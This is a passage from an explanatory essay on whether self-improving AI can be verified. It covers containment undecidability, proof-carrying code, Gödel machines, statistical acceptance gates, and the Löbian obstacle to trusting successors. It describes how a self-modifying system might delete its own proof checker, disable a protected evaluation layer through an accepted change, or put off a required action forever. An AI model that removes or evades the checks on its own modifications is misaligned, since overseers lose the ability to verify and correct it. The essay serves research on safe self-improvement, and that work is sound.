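His argument about supervisors has a similar weakness. He argues that only a general AI could supervise a general AI, so that the supervisor would need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. That may be true of a supervisor that has to work out for itself what the other system will do. A fixed proof checker doesn't have to, since somebody else has already found the proof. (Löb's theorem creates a separate difficulty for a system that must trust the proofs of its successors.)

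### The containment argument

The best-known argument of this type came five years before Gumbau Mezquita's. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) imagine a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether running program R on input D will harm humans. They describe a program, HaltHarm, that runs a program T on an input I in isolation and afterwards harms people, so it does harm exactly when T halts on I. A Harm function that worked for every program would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such function exists.

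They apply this to a superintelligent machine by assuming that it can simulate any program on any input. They conclude that no algorithm can contain the machine in every case, and that the best achievable result is a small but positive error rate.

A gate could deal with HaltHarm by rejecting every program that contains the harmful action. It would be wrong whenever T runs forever, but nobody would miss the programs it rejected. Real harmful actions aren't labeled, and "harm to humans" is very hard to specify precisely. Those are serious problems for verification, but they are problems of specification and have little to do with computability theory.

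Alfonseca and colleagues know that formal verification avoids undecidability by restricting programs and their inputs. They reject this approach for superintelligence because they think a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change must use a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as input. Their case therefore depends on a judgement about what useful machines need, and their theorem neither supports nor refutes that judgement.

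The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied within weeks. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), CSER mainly argues that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers could also build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary. CSER concedes that complex programs may still have consequences that are hard to predict in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

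The reply is right about the logic. But many of today's agents write and run their own Python code, so they are closer to the machine Alfonseca and colleagues assume than to the restricted one CSER suggests. Designers who followed CSER's advice would have to remove this ability or restrict access to it, and either could make the agents less useful.

Großmann, who doubts that anyone can solve alignment in general, reads the theorems much as CSER does. They are worst-case results, so they don't settle whether a particular restricted system is hard to verify, but they make it unlikely that one general procedure could certify alignment in open-ended use.

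### Programs that nobody designed

CSER also says that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. This is plausible for programs that people write, but it may not hold for a self-improving system, which might find its successors by searching through large numbers of programs.

Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver problem in 1962. It concerns Turing machines, which are simple models of a computer that read and write symbols on an endless tape according to a table of rules. The more states a machine has, the longer its table. The problem is to find which machine runs for the most steps among all those with n states and two symbols that eventually halt when started on a blank tape. No algorithm can find the answer for every n. If one could, it would solve the halting problem for blank tapes, because any machine that ran longer than the record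 would never halt.

Alfonseca and colleagues used the Busy Beaver problem to show how hard containment would be. When they wrote, the answer for five states was unknown, and nobody had proved that about 40 remaining machines would run forever. An online group of mostly amateur researchers has since settled all of them. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports a Coq proof that establishes whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. The longest-running five-state machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps.

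No general method exists, so they wrote a series of algorithms that each handle a large family of machines. Nearly all of the algorithms look for a set of configurations that includes the starting configuration but no halting configuration, and that no step of the machine leads out of. Membership in such a set is an invariant, and it proves that the machine runs forever.

All the algorithms failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them enters a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, too many for anyone to have discovered this by running it step by step. The Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. These machines turned up because the search covered every machine of that size, not because anyone designed them to be difficult. Blanchard and colleagues know of some six-state machines whose behaviour they believe is a hard mathematical problem.

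So hard programs can arise without deliberate effort, although at five states they were very rare. A self-improving system would also have an easier task than these researchers, who had to settle every machine, because it could discard any candidate it couldn't prove safe and try another.

Some candidates could never be verified, no matter how much hardware the system devoted to finding a proof. Researchers have built a Turing machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. If the theory is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel the theory cannot prove this. Suppose a candidate program runs this machine and does something forbidden only if the machine halts. If the theory is consistent, the candidate is safe, but a gate that demands a proof within the theory will never accept it.

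## Can every new program be required to carry its own proof?

Designers can fix the rule for accepting programs without knowing which programs the system will consider. A gate can require each candidate to come with a proof that it meets the specification, and reject it if the proof is missing or wrong. The specification, axioms and proof checker stay the same, but candidates can be of any length and use any method, including methods nobody had thought of when the system started. The gate is sound if the axioms are true of the machine and the checker works correctly. It is incomplete because some programs that meet the specification have no proof, and others have proofs that nobody has found.

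### How proof-carrying code works

The kernel is the core of an operating system and has access to all of a computer's memory. Some applications would run faster if the kernel ran parts of their code directly, but a mistake in that code could then corrupt the whole machine. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that a kernel could accept such code from anyone if it comes with a proof of its safety, an approach they called proof-carrying code.

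The kernel's designers first publish a safety policy. It includes a precondition, which states what the kernel guarantees whenever it starts an outside program, and a set of axioms and rules for writing proofs. It also includes a generator, which turns any program into a logical statement that, if true, means the program is safe.

In one example, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user's program. An entry consists of a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. The program receives the address `a` of its own entry. It may read both words, but it may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. Necula and Lee wrote a program of seven machine instructions that adds 1 to the data word when the policy allows it. In simpler notation:

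```
data = read(a + 8)
tag = read(a)
if tag != 0:
    write(a + 8, data + 1)
```

The generator works backwards from the last instruction and adds a condition for every memory access. Here it requires that `a` and `a + 8` are readable and that `a + 8` is writable if the tag at `a` is not zero. The precondition guarantees all of this, so the proof is short. If the programmer left out the test of the tag, the last condition would be that `a + 8` is writable whatever the tag. That doesn't follow from the precondition, so the programmer would have no proof to supply.

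Necula and Lee made the real program less tidy to show that low-level optimisations don't prevent a proof. The program finds the tag by adding 8 to `a` and later subtracting 8, so the proof has to show that `a + 8 - 8` equals `a`. In 64-bit arithmetic, where large sums wrap round, this holds only if `a` is a valid 64-bit number, so the precondition must also guarantee that.

When the kernel receives the code, it runs the generator itself and checks that the supplied proof establishes the resulting statement. If somebody alters the code on the way, the statement usually changes and the proof no longer establishes it. If the proof still establishes the statement, the altered code is also safe. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C and checked the proof for the table program in 1.4 milliseconds.

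### The packet filters

Necula and Lee's main experiment used packet filters, small programs that check whether each incoming network packet should be passed to an application. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, and write only to the scratch memory. It allowed only forward jumps, so every filter was certain to finish. They wrote four filters by hand for the DEC Alpha processor.

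| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size of code, proof and supporting data (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. A simple automatic prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find one, thousands of times as long as it took to check. At first, a person sometimes had to supply the prover with facts about arithmetic.

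After the check, the kernel could run the filters at full speed. The usual alternative was to interpret each filter and test every memory access as it happened, which was about ten times slower. After 1,200 packets, the TCP filter had saved as much time as the check took. That was little more than a second of traffic on the network that Necula and Lee measured.

Programs with loops are harder to prove because each loop needs an invariant, which Necula and Lee had to write by hand. They did this for a 39-instruction routine that checks the headers of IP packets. The code and proof came to 1,610 bytes and took 3.6 milliseconds to check, and the routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version.

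A proof covers only the properties specified in the policy. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) works through a routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The loop invariant, that one register holds a valid list and another holds a whole number, implies that the routine reads only permitted memory and, if it finishes, returns a whole number. But a routine that always returned zero could satisfy the same policy. Someone using this method for a self-improving system would have to write a policy that captures what makes its successors safe.

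### The Gödel machine

In proof-carrying code, a fixed kernel checks programs from outside. *Gödel Machines* (2003), by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, describes a system that checks changes to itself. This system, the Gödel machine, starts with two programs running side by side. A solver deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher looks for useful changes to any part of the software, including the searcher. The machine makes a change only after proving that the change is useful.

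The proofs start from axioms that the designers put into the initial software:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's state from one step to the next. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a 64-bit counter that holds the address of the next instruction goes up by 1 at each step, unless the program jumps or the counter is about to overflow.
- Environment axioms limit how the world may respond to what the machine does. They might give a set of probability distributions, one of which is the true one.
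- Reward and utility axioms give the costs of computing and acting, the value of various inputs, and the overall goal, such as the highest expected total reward over the machine's lifetime.
- Further axioms describe the initial software itself and supply ordinary arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling text.

The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, which build proofs line by line. A technique can add only an axiom, a line that follows from earlier lines by a rule, or a record of what the machine has read from its own memory. A technique therefore cannot add an incorrect step, so the machine needs no separate checker.

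Each technique w has a probability P(w), which is smaller for longer techniques. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least 2^−i for up to 2^i × P(w) steps. For example, if techniques are written in a language of 16 instructions, a technique 10 instructions long has a probability of 16^−10, or 2^−40. If it takes 1,024 steps, it finishes in phase 50, by which time the search may have used 2 × 10^15 steps.

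The searcher is looking for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. For a new program and a time t, it has the form

utility of switching to the new program at time t > utility of continuing with the current program at time t.

Once the searcher proves such a theorem, the machine checks that time t has not passed and then switches to the new program, which can overwrite all the old software.

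### What the optimality theorem guarantees

The right-hand side of the target theorem covers everything the current program might do, including finding a better change later. So if the machine can prove the target theorem, switching now is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher would otherwise have found. Schmidhuber calls this result the global optimality theorem.

"Globally optimal" here means better than what the machine would otherwise have done, so the new program may still be far worse than the best possible one. The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a change it can prove useful. The changes are optimal only by the machine's own utility function, so if that function leaves out safety, the machine could prove that an unsafe program is an improvement and adopt it.

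Schmidhuber assumes in his theorem that the axioms are consistent, meaning they don't contradict each other. But consistent axioms can be false. For example, the axioms could describe a machine with twice as much memory as the real one without contradicting each other, and a proof based on them could lead the real machine to adopt a program that runs out of memory. For the theorem to hold in practice, the axioms must also be true of the machine.

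The acceptance rule is also less permanent than a kernel's safety policy, because a Gödel machine may change its utility function and target theorem if it can prove that the new ones are better by the old ones' standard. Designers who want a fixed safety requirement would have to write it into the utility function so that no provable improvement removes it, or keep it outside the part that the machine can rewrite.

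### One rewrite accepted and one rejected

Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the machine does best by pressing a lever over and over. Suppose, for example, that the machine has 10^12 steps left. Each press takes one step and earns one point, and nothing else earns points. The current program is in a set-up phase that will last another 10^9 steps. The searcher evaluates a program that only presses the lever. Switching to any new program takes 100 steps.

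If the machine switches now, it earns 10^12 − 100 points. If it waits even one step before switching to this or any other program, it earns at most 10^12 − 101, and if it never switches, at most 10^12 − 10^9. Switching now is therefore best. To prove this, the machine needs the reward and environment axioms, which specify what a press earns, and the axioms about the hardware and the initial software, from which it can work out what each program will do. Schmidhuber notes that with suitable axioms such a proof can be short, so the machine can find it and accept the rewrite.

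The new program doesn't need a proof searcher, and Schmidhuber notes that in such environments the machine may delete it. After that, the machine no longer requires a proof before adopting a new program. This is harmless if the axioms are right, but if they have left something out, the machine can no longer correct itself.

Now suppose the machine has to decide whether whole numbers below 2^64 are prime. It earns one point for each right answer and loses a billion for each wrong one. Its current program tries every possible divisor up to the number's square root, which takes about 4.3 billion divisions for the largest primes. Even at one division per step, it could test only about 230 such primes in 10^12 steps.

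The Baillie–PSW test would need fewer than a thousand multiplications for each number, and it gives the right answer for every number below 2^64. Mathematicians know it is correct in that range because computers listed the nearly 32 million composite numbers below 2^64 that pass the first half of the test and confirmed that all of them fail the second half. Compiling the list took far more than 10^12 steps. Unless the designers have supplied the result as an axiom, the machine doesn't have time to prove it, so it rejects a rewrite that is fast and correct.

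A machine that rejects a program for lack of a proof may find another program that has one. In 1980 Michael Rabin proved that a composite number has at most a one in four chance of passing a certain test based on a randomly chosen number. Its chance of passing 40 independent rounds is below 10^−24, so the expected loss from wrong answers is negligible. The proof is a few pages long. A machine with a source of random numbers might therefore adopt Rabin's method and lose little by rejecting the unproven program.

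Better axioms would help, and Schmidhuber leaves open which theorems designers should include to give the proof searcher a good start. But whatever its axioms and however much computing power it has, a Gödel machine must ignore infinitely many improvements because its axioms are too weak to prove them.

### When the machine gains hardware

Schmidhuber sees no reason why a Gödel machine should not add to its own hardware. For example, a machine with a lifetime of 100 years might prove that spending 10 years building faster computers would earn it more total reward. The proof would use the environment axioms because it concerns what the machine could build from the materials around it.

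How the machine uses the new hardware determines what it can prove afterwards. If it operates a new computer as a separate device, through its ordinary inputs and outputs, the hardware axioms remain true of the original machine, but the machine can prove things about the device only as far as the environment axioms describe it. If somebody replaces the machine's own processor or extends its memory, the hardware axioms may become false or incomplete.

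Schmidhuber gives no procedure for revising the hardware axioms. He does allow the machine to change its axioms, but in his example it replaces or supplements them with theorems that already follow from them, which can't correct a description that has become wrong. The machine can also record observations in its memory, for instance that four particular bits were 1001 at step 7,775,555, but this describes a single moment, and a hardware axiom has to hold at every step. In principle, the machine could work out the new hardware axioms before changing its hardware, if its environment axioms described electronics in enough detail. Somebody would then have to get those environment axioms right at the start.

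The two algorithms compared earlier show what can go wrong. With 10^9 steps available, algorithm A handles problems ten times as large as algorithm B does, and with 10^13 steps the reverse is true. If the axioms state that 10^9 steps are available, the machine can prove that it should replace B with A. Suppose its operators install hardware that provides 10^13 steps but don't update the axioms. The proof still follows from the axioms, so the machine would still replace B with A, which would now be a mistake.

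*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) maps a scheme for self-improving language models onto the Gödel machine. People supply the axioms and the utility function as read-only data, so the system cannot rewrite its own standard of improvement. The operators must therefore correct the axioms whenever a hardware change affects them.

Proof-carrying code depends on hardware in a similar way, because the generator contains a description of the DEC Alpha's instructions. Necula and Lee left the processor's timing out of that description, so their memory-safety proofs would still hold on a faster Alpha with the same instructions. For a processor with different instructions, they would need a new generator, and the programmers would need new code and new proofs.

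### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked on an implementation of the Gödel machine and consulted MIRI about it. In a 2013 interview with MIRI, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, he described Sleight, a programming system he had built as a platform for a Gödel machine. Programs in Sleight can read and change their own code and the state of other running programs. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program had about 50 million opportunities per second to stop and inspect itself. A program could easily cripple itself, but it couldn't crash the virtual machine that ran it.

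Steunebrink considered self-inspection solved, but he was still working on the proofs. He was trying to write a precise description of how Sleight runs programs, in a form that a program inside Sleight could use. This description would take the place of the hardware axioms. He also thought Löb's theorem, which limits what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs, might be an obstacle.

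It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would work in a Gödel machine. They usually assume that the system they reason about stays the same while they run. A Gödel machine's prover has to reason about a running program that includes the prover itself, with limited time and memory.

The implementation was still unfinished in October 2013, and Steunebrink doubted that anyone could simply start a Gödel machine and wait. He expected that people would have to test and correct a growing AI system, much as they raise a child. He was also working on AERA, a design for systems that grow from a small initial program.

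### Statistics in place of proof

For today's AI systems, even stating the theorem to be proved is hard, and the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead of proofs. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) points out that the theory behind proof-based self-modification also leaves open whether a modified learning system still performs well on unseen examples.

But test scores are noisy, and a system that tries many changes will sometimes accept one that was merely lucky. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and limits the chance of ever making such a mistake. The designers choose a total allowance for error, say 5%, and each final test uses up part of it, whether or not the candidate passes. One rule allots 0.05/(k(k + 1)) to test k, so the chance of wrongly accepting a candidate is at most 2.5% on the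 first test, 0.83% on the second, 0.42% on the third, and so on.

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel when the shares are added up, and the total never exceeds 5%. The chance that at least one test goes wrong is no greater than the sum of their individual chances. So with at least 95% probability, every change the gate accepts is a real improvement, however many candidates the system tries. This holds only if the gate freezes each candidate before drawing the data for its final test, and the data fairly represent the tasks that matter.

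Later tests are stricter, so they need more data. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many paired comparisons are enough for one simple test. If a candidate is better by one percentage point and the designers want a 90% chance of accepting it, about 236,000 comparisons are enough for the first test and about 368,000 for the tenth. An improvement half as large needs four times as many. Sharper tests can use fewer.

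In a short trial, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and let the system propose further training at different learning rates. The first candidate scored 11.7 points higher than the current model during development. In the final test on 25,000 randomly drawn images, the candidate alone was right on 3,941 and the current model alone on 954, so the gate accepted the candidate. The next candidate scored 0.4 points higher during development, but in the final test it alone was right on 401 images and the current model alone on 405, so the gate rejected it.

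The trial shows that the procedure works as software, but two decisions are too few to estimate error rates over a long run. In a revision of the paper, Wu and colleagues also stopped counting some earlier results, from image recognition and a simulated lunar lander, as certified improvements.

In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each on a small numerical problem, a gate that judged candidates on only eight tasks accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5% of the runs. The statistical gate accepted no such changes in any run, but it used about nine times as many evaluations. A simpler gate that tested every candidate at the 5% level, without limiting the total chance of error across rounds, also made no errors and used slightly fewer evaluations than the statistical gate.

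### What the statistical guarantee leaves out

A Gödel machine with true axioms never makes a change that lowers its expected utility, but the statistical gate has a small probability of accepting one. The gate also compares the candidate only with the existing program, on a fixed measure of performance, rather than with everything else the system might have done. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up the global optimality theorem.

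For safety, it matters more that the gate measures an average. A program can score better on average and still do something disastrous in rare cases, and Wu and colleagues state that their result puts no limit on such losses. Testing directly for rare failures is slow. They point out that a program with zero errors in 2,000 runs could still have a true error rate of about 0.19%. At that rate, a program that ran a million times a day would fail about 1,900 times a day. A proof that a program never writes outside its permitted memory rules out every such write, as long as the axioms hold.

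Candidate programs must also be unable to change the gate itself, so Wu and colleagues keep the scoring program, the test data, the statistical test and the record of the allowance in a protected layer. New hardware is less of a problem for this gate than for a Gödel machine, because the gate measures programs on the real machine and needs no hardware axioms. But the result applies only to the conditions of the test. If a new processor changes how the program behaves, the operators need new measurements or an argument that the old ones still apply.

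The gate may also stop accepting changes altogether. Wu and colleagues prove that if the allowance is finite and the strength of evidence from any one test has a fixed limit, the system will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, found that this caution is already a problem in short runs. They tested several gates on agents that revise their own prompts, memory and workflows, using three benchmarks and two language models, with five runs of 30 rounds for each combination. One version of Wu and colleagues' gate accepted nothing, and another accepted three changes in total. With a gate that accepted any candidate with a higher score, on average 45.59% of the accepted changes were not improvements.

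The paper's method, TRUST, limits the expected share of bad changes among those accepted, rather than the chance of accepting any bad change. This lets the gate use more of its allowance for error after it has accepted some changes. On average, 2.78% of the changes it accepted were not improvements, and the agents' scores rose by 24.84 percentage points, more than with any other gate in the comparison.

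The guarantee is much weaker than these figures. Gao and colleagues set the permitted share of bad changes at 30%, and counted a change as bad only if it lowered the true score by 10 points or more. Five accepted changes could each lower the score by nine points without any of them counting as bad. None of their runs came near such a loss, but gradual decline is a known risk in medical software, where, according to Wu and colleagues, researchers call it "bio-creep".

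A limit on the share of bad changes is suitable when operators can tolerate an occasional drop in performance and reverse it, but it is a poor fit for a safety requirement. If 3 changes in 100 are unsafe, one of them may be enough to disable the protected layer, and the statistical guarantee would not apply to changes accepted after that.

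## Can a system trust a successor that proves things it cannot?

A gate that requires a proof with every program makes its decision after someone has found the proof. But a self-improving system may build a successor that searches for proofs itself and acts on them. If the successor has a thousand times the computing power, it will find proofs that its predecessor had no time to look for, and take actions that its predecessor could not have worked out. The predecessor has to approve or reject the successor before seeing any of those proofs or actions.

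### Approving a program without predicting it

Anyone who could predict every move of a strong chess program could play as well as it does. A weaker player can still predict that the program will win. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, points out that as a chess program gets stronger, we become more sure that it will win and less sure of its next move.

The same applies to a system that builds its own successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a technical report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, states the Vingean principle that a self-improving agent must reason abstractly about smarter successors, because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are. Vingean reflection means reasoning reliably in this abstract way about one's own future versions. A formal proof then refers to the successor's actions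 only in general statements such as "for every action a, if the successor takes a, then a is safe".

The standard theory of rational choice is little help here because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes, it assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Under that assumption, a successor could not discover anything new by thinking for longer. Researchers have therefore mostly studied agents that reason by formal proof. MIRI did not expect real systems to base all their behaviour on proofs, but considered this the best formal model of abstract reasoning available in 2015.

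### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory (a fixed list of axioms and rules) that includes ordinary arithmetic, such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. T can express statements about its own proofs because a proof is a finite text, and numbers can encode texts. The notation □φ means "φ has a proof in T".

Somebody who trusts T believes that every statement φ that T proves is true, written □φ → φ. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ. So T can prove that it is reliable about a statement only if it can prove the statement itself.

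The proof uses three facts about T:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- T proves that if □(φ → χ) and □φ, then □χ.
- T proves that □φ → □□φ.

It also uses a method of Gödel's for building sentences that refer to themselves. For any φ, this method gives a sentence ψ such that T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). In words, ψ means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

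1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), by the construction of ψ.
2. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 1 and the first two facts.
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 2 and the second fact.
4. □ψ → □□ψ, by the third fact.
5. □ψ → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □ψ → φ, from line 5 and the assumption that □φ → φ.
7. ψ, from line 6 and the construction of ψ.
8. □ψ, from line 7 and the first fact.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to "T has no proof of 0 = 1", or equivalently "T is consistent". By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1, a result known as Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

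### The Löbian obstacle, line by line

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) models an agent with two parts. A clever but untrusted suggester proposes an action and a proof in T that the action is at least as good as a fallback, such as doing nothing. A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is missing or wrong, the agent takes the fallback.

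For brevity, suppose the proof must establish Safe(a), meaning "action a is safe", and that T proves doing nothing is safe. Agent A follows this rule and considers building agent B, which follows the same rule with the same theory T on a faster machine. Building B is an action, so A needs a proof in T that everything B does will be safe.

1. From B's program, A can prove that B takes an action a, other than doing nothing, only after checking a proof of Safe(a) in T.
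2. So for every such action a, if B takes a, then □Safe(a).
3. A needs the conclusion that for every action a, if B takes a, then Safe(a).
4. If A doesn't know which proofs B will find, it can get from line 2 to line 3 only by showing that □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every a.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves □Safe(a) → Safe(a) only if T proves Safe(a).
6. So T would have to prove that every action whatever is safe. If T also proves that some action is unsafe, T is inconsistent.

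If T is consistent, A rejects B, although B follows the same rule that the designers thought good enough for A. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent design "tiles" if agents of that design approve successors of the same design. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a Gödel machine faces the same obstacle when it considers becoming another Gödel machine with the same theory.

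More computing power doesn't help A, since Löb's theorem applies to proofs of any length. The obstacle disappears if B can take only ten actions and A can prove each of them safe, but then A isn't relying on B's reasoning.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives a version in which a machine M builds an assistant that looks for proofs in the same theory as M. The assistant reports that it has proved a statement that M needs before it may act. M knows that the assistant reasons correctly within the theory, but the report establishes only that the statement is provable, and M needs to know that it is true. M therefore has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows that the check will succeed. M can get stuck even without an assistant, if it has a short proof that a proof exists but the proof itself is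 too long for any machine to write out.

### Three generations of weaker theories

Löb's theorem prevents a theory from proving its own reliability, but a stronger theory can prove the reliability of a weaker one. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ plus axioms stating that whatever T₁ proves is true.

Suppose agent A acts on proofs in T₂ and considers building B, which acts on proofs in T₁. B will take an action only if T₁ proves it safe, and the extra axioms of T₂ imply that whatever T₁ proves is true. A can therefore prove that all of B's actions will be safe, and it builds B. By the same argument in T₁, B can approve C, which acts on proofs in T₀. C can't approve a successor that uses T₀, so the sequence stops after three generations unless C builds something that reasons in a theory weaker than ZFC.

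The last agent may have the fastest machine and the weakest theory. An earlier section described a candidate program that does something forbidden only if a search for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) succeeds. B can prove that this program is safe because T₁ proves that ZF is consistent. If ZF is consistent, C can never prove that the program is safe, so C rejects a program that its slower predecessor would have accepted.

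Fallenstein and Soares describe a chain from T₇ down to T₀, which allows seven rewrites, and consider it unsatisfactory. The axioms follow a fixed pattern, so designers could start from T_n with n = 10^100 and never run out of rewrites in practice. They would have to accept a very long series of axioms, though all of these theories are consistent if a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Two agents with the same theory still couldn't trust each other's proofs.

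### The procrastination paradox

Designers could write a theory T with an axiom stating that whatever T itself proves is true, but by Löb's theorem T would be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares use the example of a button to show how an agent that relies on such a theory could go wrong.

The agent's goal is for somebody to press the button at some time, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or leave itself unchanged and wait. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Since it trusts its own later proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases, so it may wait. At the next step it is in the same position and reasons the same way, so it never presses the button.

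An agent that reasons in ZFC can't complete this argument, because it can't get from "I will have a proof that the button gets pressed" to "the button gets pressed". So it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle blocks this bad argument for waiting as well as good arguments for harmless rewrites, and any remedy has to allow the good arguments while still blocking the bad one. The descending chain does this because A can leave the button to B, and B can leave it to C, but C has no successor to leave it to and must press it.

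The paradox can also arise outside formal proof. Paul Christiano and colleagues had designed a system that used probabilities to get around the Löbian obstacle, and Fallenstein found that it could put off a task forever in almost the same way.

### Chains that do not run out

For some requirements, a chain of agents that each approve their successor can continue forever. Fallenstein and Soares report a 2013 result by Fallenstein that there is an infinite sequence of theories in which each theory proves only true statements and proves that the next theory is reliable about a certain kind of statement. An agent that uses one theory in the sequence can therefore approve a successor that uses the next.

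The statements have the form "for every time t, a given property holds up to t", where a computer can check the claim for any particular t. "The system never writes outside its permitted memory" has this form, but "the button gets pressed eventually" does not, because it is a claim that something happens at some time. The argument for waiting forever therefore fails. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise total reward, provided that later rewards count for less and the total is finite.

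*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains why claims that a program never does something are easier to trust than other claims. Suppose a theory T proves that a program never does X, but the program does X at step 5,000. A record of those 5,000 steps can serve as a proof in T that the program does X, so T contradicts itself. Trusting T about such claims therefore requires only that T is consistent. T can't prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove that T is consistent, but proving the stronger theory consistent takes a still stronger one, and so on without end.

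Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also contains a construction, parametric polymorphism, in which every generation uses the same theory. The theory's axioms refer to a number κ without specifying its value. When an agent trusts a successor's theorem, it has to replace κ in the theorem with κ − 1. Because κ is unspecified, the agent doesn't see it approaching zero, but the agent's guarantee covers only κ steps, and it can't tell how many that is.

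### Model polymorphism

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist then at Cambridge, built a related method in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). Their paper, *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (2015), describes a hypothetical operating system that must satisfy a safety property, such as never overwriting a certain file, and that can replace any part of itself, including the part that approves replacements.

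A large cardinal is an infinite size so large that ZFC, if consistent, can't prove that any set has it. Fallenstein and Kumar use strongly inaccessible cardinals. If one exists, the sets smaller than it form a miniature universe in which all the axioms of HOL are true, so everything HOL proves is also true there. They show how to carry these truths over to the outer logic, so that a proof in the inner copy of HOL establishes the statement itself. If t + 1 of these cardinals exist, the same method covers proofs that assume t of them exist.

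The system installs a new version v only with a proof of the following statement, called R(v) here:

for every t, if there are t nested large cardinals, then v and any versions it leads to behave safely through t updates.

The designers want to establish R(v₀) for the first version, v₀. They have already proved that v₀ is safe up to its first update.

1. Take any t, and assume t + 1 nested large cardinals.
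2. Any version v that v₀ installs comes with a proof of R(v).
3. With t + 1 cardinals, whatever HOL proves from t cardinals is true. So v behaves safely through t updates.
4. Counting the update from v₀ to v, v₀ behaves safely through t + 1 updates.

This establishes R(v₀), the same claim about v₀ that the system requires of every new version. The next version can therefore use the same argument for its own successors. With each update, the number of cardinals needed and the number of updates left to cover both fall by one.

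To conclude that v₀ is safe through any number of updates, the designers must assume that t nested cardinals exist for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar derive them all from the stronger assumption that a Mahlo cardinal exists. Set theorists use this assumption fairly often, but nobody can prove from the usual axioms that it is consistent. It is odd for an operating system's safety to depend on this assumption, but somebody has to assume something stronger than the system's own logic, and here the assumption is explicit.

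The software that builds the inner universe takes about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports difficulties that weren't apparent from the theory, the worst of which came from HOL's use of general definitions that apply to many types of object. Fallenstein and Kumar verified the reasoning principle but did not build a self-replacing system. In his slides, Kumar (2017) called proofs about AI premature because the specifications were still unclear.

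Weaver takes another approach, which needs no large cardinals. He adds a symbol for "assertible", meaning that a perfect rational justification exists, and lets the machine act when it proves that a statement is assertible. In his system, the machine can prove that every theorem of the system is assertible, so it can act on its assistant's report. It can't prove that whatever is assertible is true, and it must give up the rule that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. People outside the system have to accept that assertibility is good enough to act on. As support for this, Weaver proved that if the original axioms are true, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible.

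### When a fixed proof checker is enough

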